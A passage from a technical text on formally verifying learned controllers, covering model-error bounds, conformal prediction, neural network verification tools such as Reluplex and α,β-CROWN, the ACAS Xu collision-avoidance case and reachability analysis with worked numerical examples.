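If the plant and model run side by side from the same state, their random draws can be linked so that, whenever the two are in the same state, they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. The chance that they separate at any particular step is then at most ε, so the chance that they separate within n steps is at most nε. Until they separate, either both have failed or neither has. The probability of failure within n steps therefore differs between plant and model by at most nε.

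If the model is wrong with probability at most ε = 0.001 per step, its failure probability over 50 steps differs from the plant's by at most 0.05. So if a verifier proves that the model fails with probability at most 0.01, the plant fails with probability at most 0.06. Over 1,000 steps the bound is 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than that. Multiplying the per-step probabilities that the model and plant agree gives a slightly tighter bound over n steps, 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is 0.049 at 50 steps and 0.63 at 1,000. The 1,000-step bound is still useless for a safety claim. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same expression when they say that a policy proved safe in a model that is wrong with probability at most ε per step should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

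The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning theory, applies this reasoning to expected reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model has the rewards right, the value of a policy in the model differs from its value on the plant by at most

γε / (1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects the effective number of steps, and the other reflects the reward that can differ once the two runs separate. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.001, the difference in value is at most 0.38, out of a highest possible value of 20. For training, the model is therefore accurate to within 2 percent of that maximum, but it is nearly useless for a safety claim covering 1,000 steps.

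Total variation suits plants with substantial randomness. For nearly deterministic plants, the verifier should instead measure error as a distance between states, as in the one-variable example. If a plant moves to exactly 0.71 and the model predicts exactly 0.70, the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, even though the prediction is off by only 0.01.

### Where a bound comes from

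All these calculations start from a bound on the one-step error. Measurements give the error only at the states where they were taken, so bounding it at other states requires an assumption about how those states relate to the measured ones.

A Lipschitz constant is a limit on how fast a function can change. The model error (a − 1.1)x has a slope of at most 0.1, so its Lipschitz constant is 0.1. If a tester measures the error at ten evenly spaced states between −1 and 1, no state is more than 0.1 from a measurement, and the error anywhere is at most the nearest measured value plus 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The number of measurements grows quickly with the number of state variables. At ten points per variable, the pole on its cart, which has four, needs 10,000 measurements, and a drone with twelve needs a trillion. If the tester estimates the constant from the steepest change in noise-free data, the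 estimate may be too low but never too high, because a steeper place may lie between the samples.

A simulation-gap function uses such constants to bound the difference between a simple model and a simulator separately for each state and action. For the one-variable plant it could be 0.1|x|, which is zero at the set point, where a constant bound of 0.1 would overstate the error. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) extends an earlier version that assumed a simulator without randomness. With a controller based on that earlier version, a small wheeled robot collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from the same starting point.

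The method builds the new function from sample states that cover the whole region. It runs the simulator repeatedly from each state with every permitted action and averages the results. It then fits a function, such as a polynomial, that lies above all the measured differences. Finally, it raises this function by a Lipschitz constant times the sample spacing, plus an allowance for the noise in the averages.

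The function has three limits that matter to a verifier. It bounds the error in the average next state, so the spread of individual outcomes needs a separate allowance. In the theorem, its confidence level holds for each state and action singly, so a verifier making a claim about a whole run has to add up the risks. The comparison is also between two models. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator closely approximates reality, which only measurements on the plant can confirm.

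A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, can bound the error of a learned model. Given recorded transitions, it predicts the next state for any state and action, with a standard deviation that is small near the data and large far from them. If the dynamics are as smooth as the method assumes, the true next state is, with high probability, within a known multiple of the standard deviation from the prediction. Stability proofs for learned dynamics often start from this bound. The smoothness assumption is hard to check, and it tends to fail at abrupt events such as a foot striking the ground, where the bound may be far too small.

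### Conformal prediction and the number of samples

Conformal prediction bounds the model's error without assuming smoothness. The verifier sets aside n transitions not used in training, computes the model's error on each, and sorts the errors. If the next error in operation comes from the same source as these, it is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1. The chance that it exceeds the largest of the n earlier errors is therefore at most 1/(n + 1).

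Suppose the error bound should hold throughout a run of 40 steps with probability 95 percent. Splitting the permitted risk of 0.05 equally leaves 0.05/40 = 0.00125 for each step. Even the largest of n calibration errors is a valid bound for a step only if 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.00125, so the method needs at least 799 calibration transitions. With fewer, it can return only an infinite bound. For 99 percent confidence, the minimum rises to 3,999.

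Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, split the risk this way for a latent world model that predicts from camera images, and use the resulting bounds inside a planner. They train a network to estimate the size and direction of the model's error in each state, which determines the shape of the bound. Because that network may be badly calibrated, they then use conformal prediction to set the bound's overall scale. The bound applies to errors in latent states, so to relate it to safety they also need a classifier that separates safe from unsafe latent states. They calibrate the classifier's threshold on held-out images of violations.

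A verifier who can repeat whole runs needs less data. If the largest error in each 40-step run is taken as a single score, 19 independent runs are enough for a 95 percent bound, because 1/(19 + 1) = 0.05. This method does not require splitting the risk or treating successive transitions in a run as independent. In either version, the 95 percent is an average over possible calibration sets as well as future runs. A verifier who draws 19 unusually easy runs will get a bound that is too small, and the calculation will not reveal this.

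### Why optimisation finds the model's errors

The condition that operation and calibration errors come from the same source is formally called exchangeability, which means that shuffling them together must not change their joint probabilities. Optimising a policy against the model tends to violate this condition.

A planner compares many possible plans and picks the one with the best predicted result. Each prediction is the true result plus an error, so the planner is more likely to pick plans whose predictions are too high. If 1,000 plans are equally good and their predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the prediction for the chosen plan is on average about 3.2 too high. Training a policy in a learned model has the same effect over a longer time, since every update favours actions that the model predicts will do well, including those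 whose predictions are too high.

The warehouse shortcut that Delgrange describes illustrates how a conformal bound can fail when the policy changes. Suppose the verifier calibrates on 8,000 transitions from an early policy, of which eight are from the shortcut, where the model is badly wrong. At a risk of 0.00125 per step, the method may leave the nine largest errors above the bound, so all eight shortcut errors can exceed it. The bound is valid for the early policy, which rarely takes the shortcut. If further training in the model then makes the shortcut the standard route, the error exceeds the bound on every trip. This can happen without any mistake in the calculation, because the guarantee covers only the policy that generated the calibration data.

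Delgrange observes that current estimates of a model's error often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored state space. The proposed remedy is to update the error estimates as the policy changes, and to have the verifier treat the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough data from it. Safe policy improvement is a related but stricter method. It keeps every model that is consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it improves on the current one in all of them. According to Delgrange, these methods need a lot of data and do not scale to general state spaces.

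Nath and colleagues state that they assume exchangeability for the closed loop. They support the assumption by calibrating on randomised runs with varied starts and goals, and they confine the planner to a region of latent space that holds most of the calibration data. A verifier can go further by freezing the controller and calibrating on its runs, though each retraining then requires new runs. If the planner uses the bound, changing the bound changes its plans, so the calibration runs no longer quite match the final controller. Checking whether the bound still holds then requires fresh runs of the final version.

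### When small errors are costly

For some plants, even a very good model is not good enough. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) studies linear systems whose controller sees only noisy, partial measurements and must keep a quadratic cost low, which penalizes large deviations and large actions. This is the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) problem. When the system is known, an exact formula gives the best controller, which estimates the state from past measurements and multiplies the estimate by a fixed matrix. But a counterexample by Doyle showed long ago that this optimal controller can be arbitrarily fragile, meaning that for some plants a tiny change in the dynamics ruins it.

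Lee and colleagues prove a lower bound on the excess cost, which is the amount by which a learned controller's cost exceeds the best possible. The bound applies to the worst case among plants close to the one in question. It depends on how sensitive the cost is to each unknown parameter and how much information the recorded data contain about that parameter. If there is one unknown parameter, the cost has curvature H, and each run provides information I, then N runs leave a squared estimation error of about 1/(NI). The excess cost is then roughly H/(2NI), so a plant is hard to learn when H is large and I is small.

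The theorem holds for any method that turns the recorded data into a stabilising linear controller, so model-free learners face the same difficulty as methods that estimate a model. Giving the controller a longer history of measurements, a common practice in reinforcement learning, does not remove the difficulty. The results suggest that, with very large amounts of data, no method does better than estimating a model and then designing the controller as if that model were correct.

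The theorem concerns average cost in linear systems and data collected in advance, so it gives no probability of a crash. It is useful to a verifier as a warning about error thresholds, because a one-step error of 1 percent may be harmless on one plant and cause failure on another. Only an analysis of the feedback loop can distinguish the two cases. On a fragile plant, experiments that excite the sensitive parameters help more than additional routine data. Sometimes it is better to change the plant, for instance by adding a sensor.

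### The missing validity certificate

Ghosh addresses the same gap using an older field, reduced-order modelling. Since the late 1990s, engineers have compressed slow physical simulations into models that track a few dominant patterns and run fast enough for control. These models have much the same parts as a learned world model, with a compressed state, a rule for how it changes and a way to convert it back to physical quantities. For some of them, engineers also derived an error bound from the mathematics of the approximation before anyone used the prediction. Ghosh's main example is a data centre where about a hundred temperature sensors fed such a model, and the bound determined when the cooling controller could rely on it.

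Learned world models have no comparable certificate, and Ghosh considers this a greater obstacle to using them in power grids or chemical plants than their accuracy. The paper is a position paper by an independent researcher, and its comparison needs care because the old certificates were modest. They held for seconds, relied on constants that engineers had to recalibrate for each installation, and applied to models that could combine their patterns only linearly. Neural networks can combine patterns nonlinearly, but they lack the structure used to derive the bounds. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) likewise describes turning neural dynamics into verifiable predictions as an open engineering problem, and predicts that some gap between simulation and reality will always remain.

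Ghosh proposes an acceptance test that a verifier could adopt today. For every action it proposes, a model must either predict the consequence within a certified tolerance or flag that it cannot. Using disagreement among an ensemble of networks to estimate the error does not pass, because the networks may agree and all be wrong. A conformal bound is a weaker certificate, valid only while the controller's runs resemble those used to calibrate the bound.

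## Checking the policy network on its own

Step-wise checks determine whether a network avoids a forbidden output for every input in a given region, and they need no environment model. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot whose policy takes distances from a laser scanner as input and scores three actions: forward, left and right. The region contains every reading that bounded sensor noise could produce when an obstacle is directly ahead, and the forbidden output is any set of scores in which "forward" is highest. Running the network on a million such readings may reveal a violation, but it cannot prove that there is none, because the region contains infinitely many readings.

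Most tools for this work on networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of the previous layer's values and outputs max(0, z), so it is either active (z is positive and passes through) or inactive (the output is zero). If every unit stays in one state throughout the region, the network is a linear formula there, which is easy to check. Units that can be in either state within the region make checking difficult.

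### Bounds and splitting

The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x. If x is between −1 and 1, the true range of y is [0, 1], so the network meets a requirement that y never exceed 1.5.

The simplest method carries a lower and an upper bound through each layer. Both x and −x lie in [−1, 1], so each unit's output lies in [0, 1] and the sum lies in [0, 2]. These bounds are sound but too wide to prove the requirement, because the method treats the two units as independent even though they can never both output 1.

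Splitting the region at zero solves the problem. For x in [0, 1], the first unit's output is in [0, 1] and the second's is exactly 0, so y is at most 1. For x in [-1, 0], the units swap roles and the same bound holds. In general, if the computed range contains no forbidden output, the tool has proved the property for that region. If every output in the range is forbidden, the property is false. If the range contains both allowed and forbidden outputs, the tool splits the region and repeats the computation on each part.

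Better bounds reduce the number of splits. The tool α,β-CROWN bounds each unit by straight lines instead of constants. On [−1, 1], ReLU(x) lies below the line (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) below (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives y ≤ 1 without a split. To bound a unit from below, the tool can use α times the unit's input, for any α between 0 and 1. Using the same α for both units gives y ≥ 0, which is exact, while using 1 for ReLU(x) and 0 for ReLU(−x) gives only y ≥ x, which can be as low as −1. The tool therefore searches for good values of α. The β in its name refers to extra multipliers that bring the conditions of a split, such as "this unit is active", into the bounds. Large networks still need splits, and the tool can split on a unit's state as well as on the input.

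### Exact solving

An exact solver searches for an input that violates the property, and if a complete search finds none, the property holds. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs. The solver writes the network as linear equations and temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent while it repairs violations one at a time.

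They demonstrate it on the same two-unit network, asking whether some x in [0, 1] gives an output y of at least 0.5. The solver starts with every value at zero. Since y is too low, it sets y to 0.5. Now y no longer equals the sum of the two units' outputs, so the solver raises the first unit's output to 0.5. That unit's input must then also be 0.5, which requires x = 0.5. The second unit now receives −0.5 and outputs 0, so all the values are consistent, and the solver has found an input without trying any cases separately.

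If the query is instead whether y can reach 1.5 for x in [−1, 1], the repairs cannot succeed, and the solver can split on the first unit. If that unit is active, x is at least 0 and y equals x. If it is inactive, y equals −x. In both cases y is at most 1, which proves that it stays below 1.5.

Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a new search procedure that minimises the total violation of the ReLU constraints. At every stage of the search, Marabou also computes linear bounds of the kind described above, so the two families of methods now overlap.

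Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that rounding errors prevent it from guaranteeing soundness. Marabou can produce a proof certificate for a separate program to check, but only some of its features support this. A verifier given the result "proved" should therefore ask whether the tool produced a certificate and whether a separate program checked it.

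### Why the exact problem is hard

A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of active and inactive units. A verification method may avoid checking most of them, but researchers don't expect to find one that is fast for every network. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, so such a method could also be used to quickly solve a large class of other problems that have no known fast solution.

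The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. Network inputs can take any value, so the construction must first force each of them to be 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, do this with a shifted copy of the two-unit network,

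ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They introduced it to repair the proof by Katz and colleagues, whose version accepted every value between 0 and 1.

A clause such as "A or B or not C" then becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − (1 − C)), where 1 − C stands for "not C". This equals 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it does not. The network adds these values, so with m clauses it outputs m only if all of them hold. Deciding whether it can output m therefore amounts to solving the puzzle. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. It becomes tractable if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit.

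These results concern the worst case. On real networks, Katz and colleagues found that after splitting on about a tenth of the units, the bounds often determined the state of all the others.

### The ACAS Xu networks

These networks came from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It is a variant of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to replace the system now on large commercial aircraft. The designers modelled encounters between two aircraft as a Markov decision process with explicit probabilities, and computed the advisories by dynamic programming, which works backwards in time. To score an advisory in a given state, it averages over the possible next states, whose expected costs it has already computed. The designers thus planned with a hand-written model and needed no trial and error.

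The result was a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft hardware had enough memory for it. Engineers therefore trained networks to reproduce the table's scores. The version that Katz and colleagues checked has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Together they occupy less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes a distance, two angles and two speeds as input. It scores five advisories ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

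Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. One requires that "clear of conflict" not have the best score when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks tested, in just under eight hours of computing. Another limits the score of "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours and timed out on the other four.

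Two properties failed. One required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option for a distant, slow intruder, and 35 of 36 networks violated it. The investigators later judged this acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so the requirement was too strict. The other failure was a real defect in one network, which could recommend something other than "weak left" or "clear of conflict" when the vertical separation was large and the previous advisory was "weak left". The counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the lookup table that had also appeared in simulations, and the team planned to retrain the network.

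For these checks, Reluplex needed only the weights, the input regions and the required outputs. It did not use the probabilities in the encounter model, so it would have returned the same answers if a model-free learner had produced the same weights. A network check therefore applies equally to both kinds of learning. A model can still help people decide which properties to check, as the lookup table did here.

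Some requirements concern only the decision itself, and a step-wise check can settle them completely. Wu and colleagues give the example of Decima, a learned scheduler for computing jobs, whose users should not be able to get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. Marabou proved that this requirement held for most of the job profiles examined and found violations in others.

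### Separate proofs about ACAS X

Other researchers tried to prove that ACAS X prevents collisions, starting from its lookup table for vertical advisories. According to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), the table defines 29,212,664 regions and at least half a trillion cases, too many to check directly. The researchers instead derived a safe region for each advisory, a set of relative positions and speeds from which following the advisory avoids a collision. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates one of the resulting theorems in Fulton and Platzer's closed-loop notation. Under this theorem, the aircraft never collide if they start in a safe region and the system gives a new advisory only inside that advisory's safe region. The proofs depend on assumptions about factors such as the pilot's reaction time.

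Comparing the table with these regions exposed questionable advice. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Platzer shows an encounter in which ACAS X issues "DNC" (do not climb), although climbing or making no change would not lead to a collision. But the original proofs took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a way to derive the regions automatically.

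Safe regions also make network checks more useful. Once someone has proved where an advisory is safe, a step-wise check can test whether the network ever gives it outside that region. Katz and colleagues suggested combining the two methods. Applying the combination to ACAS Xu would require new regions, because that system commands turns.

### Comparing tools and listing unsafe inputs

Marzari and colleagues also compare verification tools on ReLU policies for ACAS Xu, the pole on a cart, the simulated landing task and a task where one aircraft joins another in formation. The tools checked that bounded sensor noise would not change the policy's action. Many tools performed similarly on ACAS Xu. On the other tasks, bound propagation outperformed exact solving as the number of properties grew, and α,β-CROWN was among the tools that scaled best. Marzari and colleagues recommend exact solvers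 mainly for debugging, where a concrete counterexample is valuable.

A single counterexample doesn't show how much of the input region is unsafe. Enumeration methods try to compute the whole set of inputs that produce a forbidden output. This is harder still, since it amounts to counting solutions as well as finding one. Marzari and colleagues report these results for a vertical collision avoidance network and the formation task:

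| Task | Method | Share of unsafe region found | Approximation error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical collision avoidance | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Formation flying | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

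On the first task, the approximate methods are about 500 to 21,000 times faster than the exact one, but they miss about a tenth of the unsafe region. An input missing from their lists may still be unsafe, so the lists cannot be used to prove safety. The lists can help engineers decide where to collect more training data or where a safety filter should intervene. Marzari is also an author of ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe, and the figures come from that earlier work, so an independent comparison would be useful.

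Most of these tools cannot handle policies with memory. A recurrent network combines each observation with a hidden state that summarises earlier ones, so a verifier has to know which hidden states can occur. A simple box around them usually includes states that no real history produces, and the tool then reports violations that could never happen. Most existing methods avoid this problem by analysing only a small, fixed number of steps. Transformers, which weigh all the observations in a history against each other, add further difficulty because their central operations are not piecewise linear and the history varies in length. Marzari and colleagues list both kinds of policy as open challenges.

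Checking some model-based controllers from sensor reading to action requires reasoning about the world model's memory as well as the policy network. In DreamerV3, for example, the policy takes as input latent states computed by a recurrent world model. A model-free policy with a recurrent network also has memory that the check must cover.

### Extracting a decision tree

Much of the difficulty comes from the policy being a neural network. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) observes that the complexity that makes learned robot policies useful also makes it hard to have confidence in them. One response is to replace the network with something simpler. VIPER (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) trains a decision tree to imitate the network. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the pole's angle is above 0.1, and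 each path through them ends in a leaf with a fixed action.

VIPER first runs the network, records the states it visits and fits a decision tree to its actions. It then runs the tree, whose mistakes lead to other states, labels those states with the actions the network would have taken, and fits a new tree to the enlarged data. VIPER repeats this for several rounds and keeps the tree that performs best in tests. The original model-free learner's Q-values help with verification here, because VIPER uses them to give more weight to states where a wrong action would greatly reduce future reward.

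A step-wise check on a small tree is easy because each leaf covers a simple box of inputs. The verifier looks for a leaf that assigns a forbidden action and overlaps the region being checked.

Suppose a tree with three leaves imitates the policy u = −0.4x on the one-variable plant. It applies −0.25 when x is above 0.25, +0.25 when x is below −0.25, and zero in between. From the upper leaf, the next state lies between 0 and 0.95 for every permitted load, and from the middle leaf its magnitude is at most 0.3. The lower leaf mirrors the upper one, so the plant stays within its limit. But the original policy brings the plant steadily to its set point, whereas with the tree, under a heavy load, the plant repeatedly drifts away and is pushed back. A larger tree would imitate the network more closely but would be harder to read and check, and trees are poorly suited to camera images. The proof covers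 only the tree, so the operator must install the tree in place of the network.

### Correct at each step and unsafe over time

Even a complete set of proofs about single steps does not show what happens when the policy runs. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, put the ACAS Xu networks in a loop with simple equations of flight. They assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that follows every advisory at once. Their search usually took less than a minute to find a starting state from which the two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other with no vertical separation. In one such run, the advised aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger.

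Since those networks had failed two of the ten properties, one might suspect that stricter step-wise checks would have prevented the collisions. The gentle policy for the one-variable plant, u = −0.15x, has no such defects. As a network it is

u = 0.15 ReLU(−x) − 0.15 ReLU(x)

and interval bounds prove without a split that, within the safety limit, the action never exceeds 0.15 in size, well below the actuator's 0.5. The action always pushes towards the set point, and an error of 0.01 in the sensor reading changes it by only 0.0015. The policy passes every check that a verifier could write from the network and the actuator alone. A requirement that the push be at least 0.2|x| would reject it, but deriving that number requires knowing that the plant's factor a can reach 1.2. Under that load each step multiplies x by 1.05, so a plant that starts at 0.5 crosses the safety limit on the fifteenth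 step.

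## Computing every state the controlled system can reach

A test run can show that the gentle policy fails under a heavy load, but only for the starting state and load that the tester tries. Reachability analysis covers all permitted starting states and loads at once. It computes a set that contains every state the closed loop can enter, and checks whether any state in that set is unsafe.

The verification tool begins with a set of states, usually a box that gives a range for each state variable. For every control step, it then repeats the same operations:

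1. Bound the actions that the policy can choose anywhere in the set.
2. Push the states and actions through the model to get a set containing every predicted next state.
3. Enlarge that set by the bound on the model's error.
4. Check whether the result overlaps the unsafe states. If it does, the proof has failed. If not, use it as the starting set for the next step.

If 40 steps pass without an overlap, the closed loop is safe for 40 steps, provided the model's error stays within its bound. An overlap doesn't prove the loop unsafe, because each operation may over-approximate, and the overlapping part may contain no state that the closed loop can enter. Better tools reduce this problem but can't remove it. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, note that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix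 continuous motion with discrete switching, so no algorithm can give the right answer in every case.

Most plants also keep moving between control steps. A robot that travels at 10 metres per second and chooses an action twice a second covers five metres between decisions, so it could pass through a thin wall without being inside it at any step. For such plants the tool must also bound the states visited between steps, and the result is called a reachable tube.

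A finite computation can sometimes prove safety for all time. If the reachable set after some step lies inside the reachable set before that step, the closed loop can never leave the earlier set, so the tool can stop computing.

### Keeping the link between state and action

Suppose the one-variable plant runs the policy u = −0.4x and starts anywhere in |x| ≤ 1. The model predicts a next state of 1.1x + u, with an error of at most 0.1 while the plant stays within its limit.

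A simple tool bounds each quantity separately. It finds that 1.1x lies between −1.1 and 1.1 and that u lies between −0.4 and 0.4. Adding these ranges and the error gives a next state of up to 1.6 in size, so the tool reports a possible violation. This is a false alarm, because the next state could reach 1.6 only if the policy pushed upwards by 0.4 at x = 1, where it actually pushes downwards by 0.4.

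A better tool keeps the action as a formula in x, so 1.1x − 0.4x simplifies to 0.7x, and a set of radius r becomes a set of radius 0.7r + 0.1. Bounding the state and the action separately gives a radius of 1.5r + 0.1 instead.

| Step | Radius with state and action linked | Radius with state and action treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.562 | 3.85 |

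The last two figures in the right-hand column are only illustrative, since the error bound of 0.1 does not hold outside the limit. The proof is complete after one step, because the set of radius 0.8 lies inside the starting set. The linked radius tends to 1/3 instead of zero because the calculation allows an error of 0.1 everywhere, even at the set point. With the tighter bound 0.1|x|, each step multiplies the radius by 0.8, so the computed set shrinks towards zero.

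### Taylor models and linear bounds

A Taylor model automates this simplification, which nobody can do by hand for a plant with many variables and a neural network in the loop. It represents each quantity as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval that covers everything the polynomial leaves out. If s is the starting state of the one-variable plant, the state is 0.7s + [−0.1, 0.1] after one step, 0.49s + [−0.17, 0.17] after two and 0.343s + [−0.219, 0.219] after three. With s between −1 and 1, these give the radii in the middle column of the table. Terms cancel because the tool also writes the action in terms of s.

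The interval also covers the error from replacing nonlinear terms with linear ones. For example, the equations for a pole on a cart contain sin θ, where θ is the pole's angle. For angles up to 0.5 radians, sin θ lies in θ + [−0.021, 0.021], so the tool can replace sin θ with θ plus this small interval.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes DiffReach, a tool that applies these ideas to differential equations and networks together. For each short slice of time in a differential equation, DiffReach computes a polynomial that approximates the motion and guesses an interval for the error. It then integrates the equation once more, starting from the polynomial plus the guessed interval. If the resulting error fits inside the guess, the enclosure is valid. Otherwise, the tool enlarges the guess and tries again.

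To bound a network's output, DiffReach uses CROWN, the linear bound method that α,β-CROWN builds on, but forces the upper and lower bounds to have the same slope. This gives a simple Taylor model of the output, made up of one linear formula plus an interval. Earlier tools that combine Taylor models with CROWN usually convert the states to a plain box before passing them to the network, and so lose the link to the starting state.

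The network bounds cost some precision. Written as a network, the policy above is

u = 0.4 ReLU(−x) − 0.4 ReLU(x)

For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between x/2 and x/2 + 1/2. Bounding both units with such lines shows only that u is within 0.2 of −0.4x. The radius after one step is then 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1, which equals the safety limit, so the proof succeeds with no margin. Splitting the set at zero brings the radius back to 0.8.

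### Why the computed sets grow

The surplus can grow over a long horizon because the surplus from each step becomes part of the starting set for the next. The plant's dynamics may then enlarge it, as they do the forecast error in an unstable system. A larger set is also harder to approximate. Doubling the range of the pole's angle to one radian raises the allowance for the sine about eightfold, from 0.021 to 0.167, which enlarges the next set further.

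Boxes also cause a problem called the wrapping effect. Suppose the dynamics rotate a square set of states by 45 degrees at each step without changing its size. The smallest upright box around the rotated square has sides 1.41 times as long. If the tool keeps only that box, each step enlarges it by the same factor, and after eight steps the sides are 16 times too long. A tool that keeps the linear relation to the starting state avoids this growth because it rotates the original square instead of a new box.

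Shen and Chou compared DiffReach with immrax, a fast tool that propagates intervals. Over ten steps of a drone's equations of motion, immrax returned infinitely large sets in up to 95 percent of trials. DiffReach took about as long and gave much tighter sets, but its sets also became looser over longer runs. For a drone with a network controller, the volume of its sets was typically 1.9 times that of the region reached by sampled runs. When they extended the horizon fivefold, the ratio rose to 18.6, excluding the 42 percent of runs in which the computed set became infinite. Splitting the starting set into eight parts reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of runs with infinite sets to 24 percent.

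In some tests, adding state variables caused less difficulty than lengthening the horizon. For six drones joined by spring-like forces, with a total of 72 state variables, DiffReach computed 100 steps (two seconds of flight) in about 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single drone. Its ranges for the drones' positions were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 sampled runs. An arm with ten joints and 40 state variables was harder. The computed range for the position of its tip was 0.84 wide in one direction, compared with 0.48 from sampling, and splitting the starting set into 512 parts reduced the computed width only to 0.74. Because sampling can miss extreme states, the true excess may be somewhat smaller than these comparisons suggest. Shen and Chou add that systems with abrupt contacts, such as robots that grasp or walk, remain difficult.

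### Working backwards from the unsafe states

The tool can also start from the unsafe states and compute which states could lead to them. Hamilton-Jacobi analysis does this on a grid. At each grid point x it stores a number Vₙ(x), the smallest safety margin the closed loop will have over the next n steps if every uncertain quantity takes its worst value. The calculation works backwards in time:

Vₙ(x) = min { margin at x, worst Vₙ₋₁(x′) }

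where "worst" means the lowest value over all next states x′ that the uncertainty allows. In continuous time this rule becomes a partial differential equation. If V is negative at a state, the closed loop can fail from there.

For the one-variable plant, the margin is 1 − |x|. Under the gentle policy, the heaviest load multiplies x by 1.05 at every step, so V₁₅(x) = 1 − 1.05¹⁵|x|. This is positive if |x| is at most 0.48, so the policy is safe for 15 steps from those starting states. It is safe for 30 steps if |x| starts at 0.23 or less. An operator who needs only short runs could therefore use even this policy by restricting the plant's starting state.

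*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies the method to controllers that receive only an imperfect estimate of the state. It combines the estimator, policy and plant into one closed loop, and lets an imaginary adversary choose the estimation error within fixed bounds. In the first case, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second while a network estimates its position and heading from camera images. A simple formula uses these estimates to steer the aircraft, which must stay within 10 metres of the centre line for 20 seconds. The error bounds came from test images made in a flight simulator. The original controller was safe with bounds that covered 99.68 percent of the observed errors, but not with bounds that covered 99.7 percent. Other settings of the steering formula were safe at the wider bounds.

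The remaining 0.32 percent is about one image in 300. At ten images a second, a run contains 200 images, and if the errors were independent, about half of all runs would include at least one error outside the bounds. The proof does not cover those runs, although a single such error would not necessarily take the aircraft off the runway.

Their second case is a rover that drives in the dark among obstacles. Its position estimate grows less accurate until it switches on its headlights. A network controller imitates a planner, and α,β-CROWN bounds the controller's actions for each range of possible estimates. The analysis covers five seconds and shows how long the rover can safely drive before it needs the lights. As a check, they simulated the original planner 10,000 times from each grid state, with random estimation errors. The simulations missed many states from which a worst-case sequence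 of errors leads to a collision.

In a simplified version of the rover task, Lin and colleagues compared their method with NNV 2.0, a tool that propagates sets. Wrapping made NNV's sets of unsafe starting states 1.9 times as large as theirs for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. The comparison covers a single controller, and the developers of the newer method ran it themselves.

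Both of their proofs are for systems with known equations and only three state variables. The systems are this small because each added variable multiplies the number of grid points. At 100 points per variable, a system with three variables needs a million grid points, and a drone with twelve needs 10²⁴.

### When the model is itself a network

The procedure works for any policy, but traditional analyses of learned controllers need the plant's dynamics or a reconstruction of them, as the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. For a model-free policy such as u = −0.4x, someone has to supply a model of the plant.

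Model-based learning supplies a model from the start, but the model is often a network, which the tool must also bound. Suppose the model for the one-variable plant is

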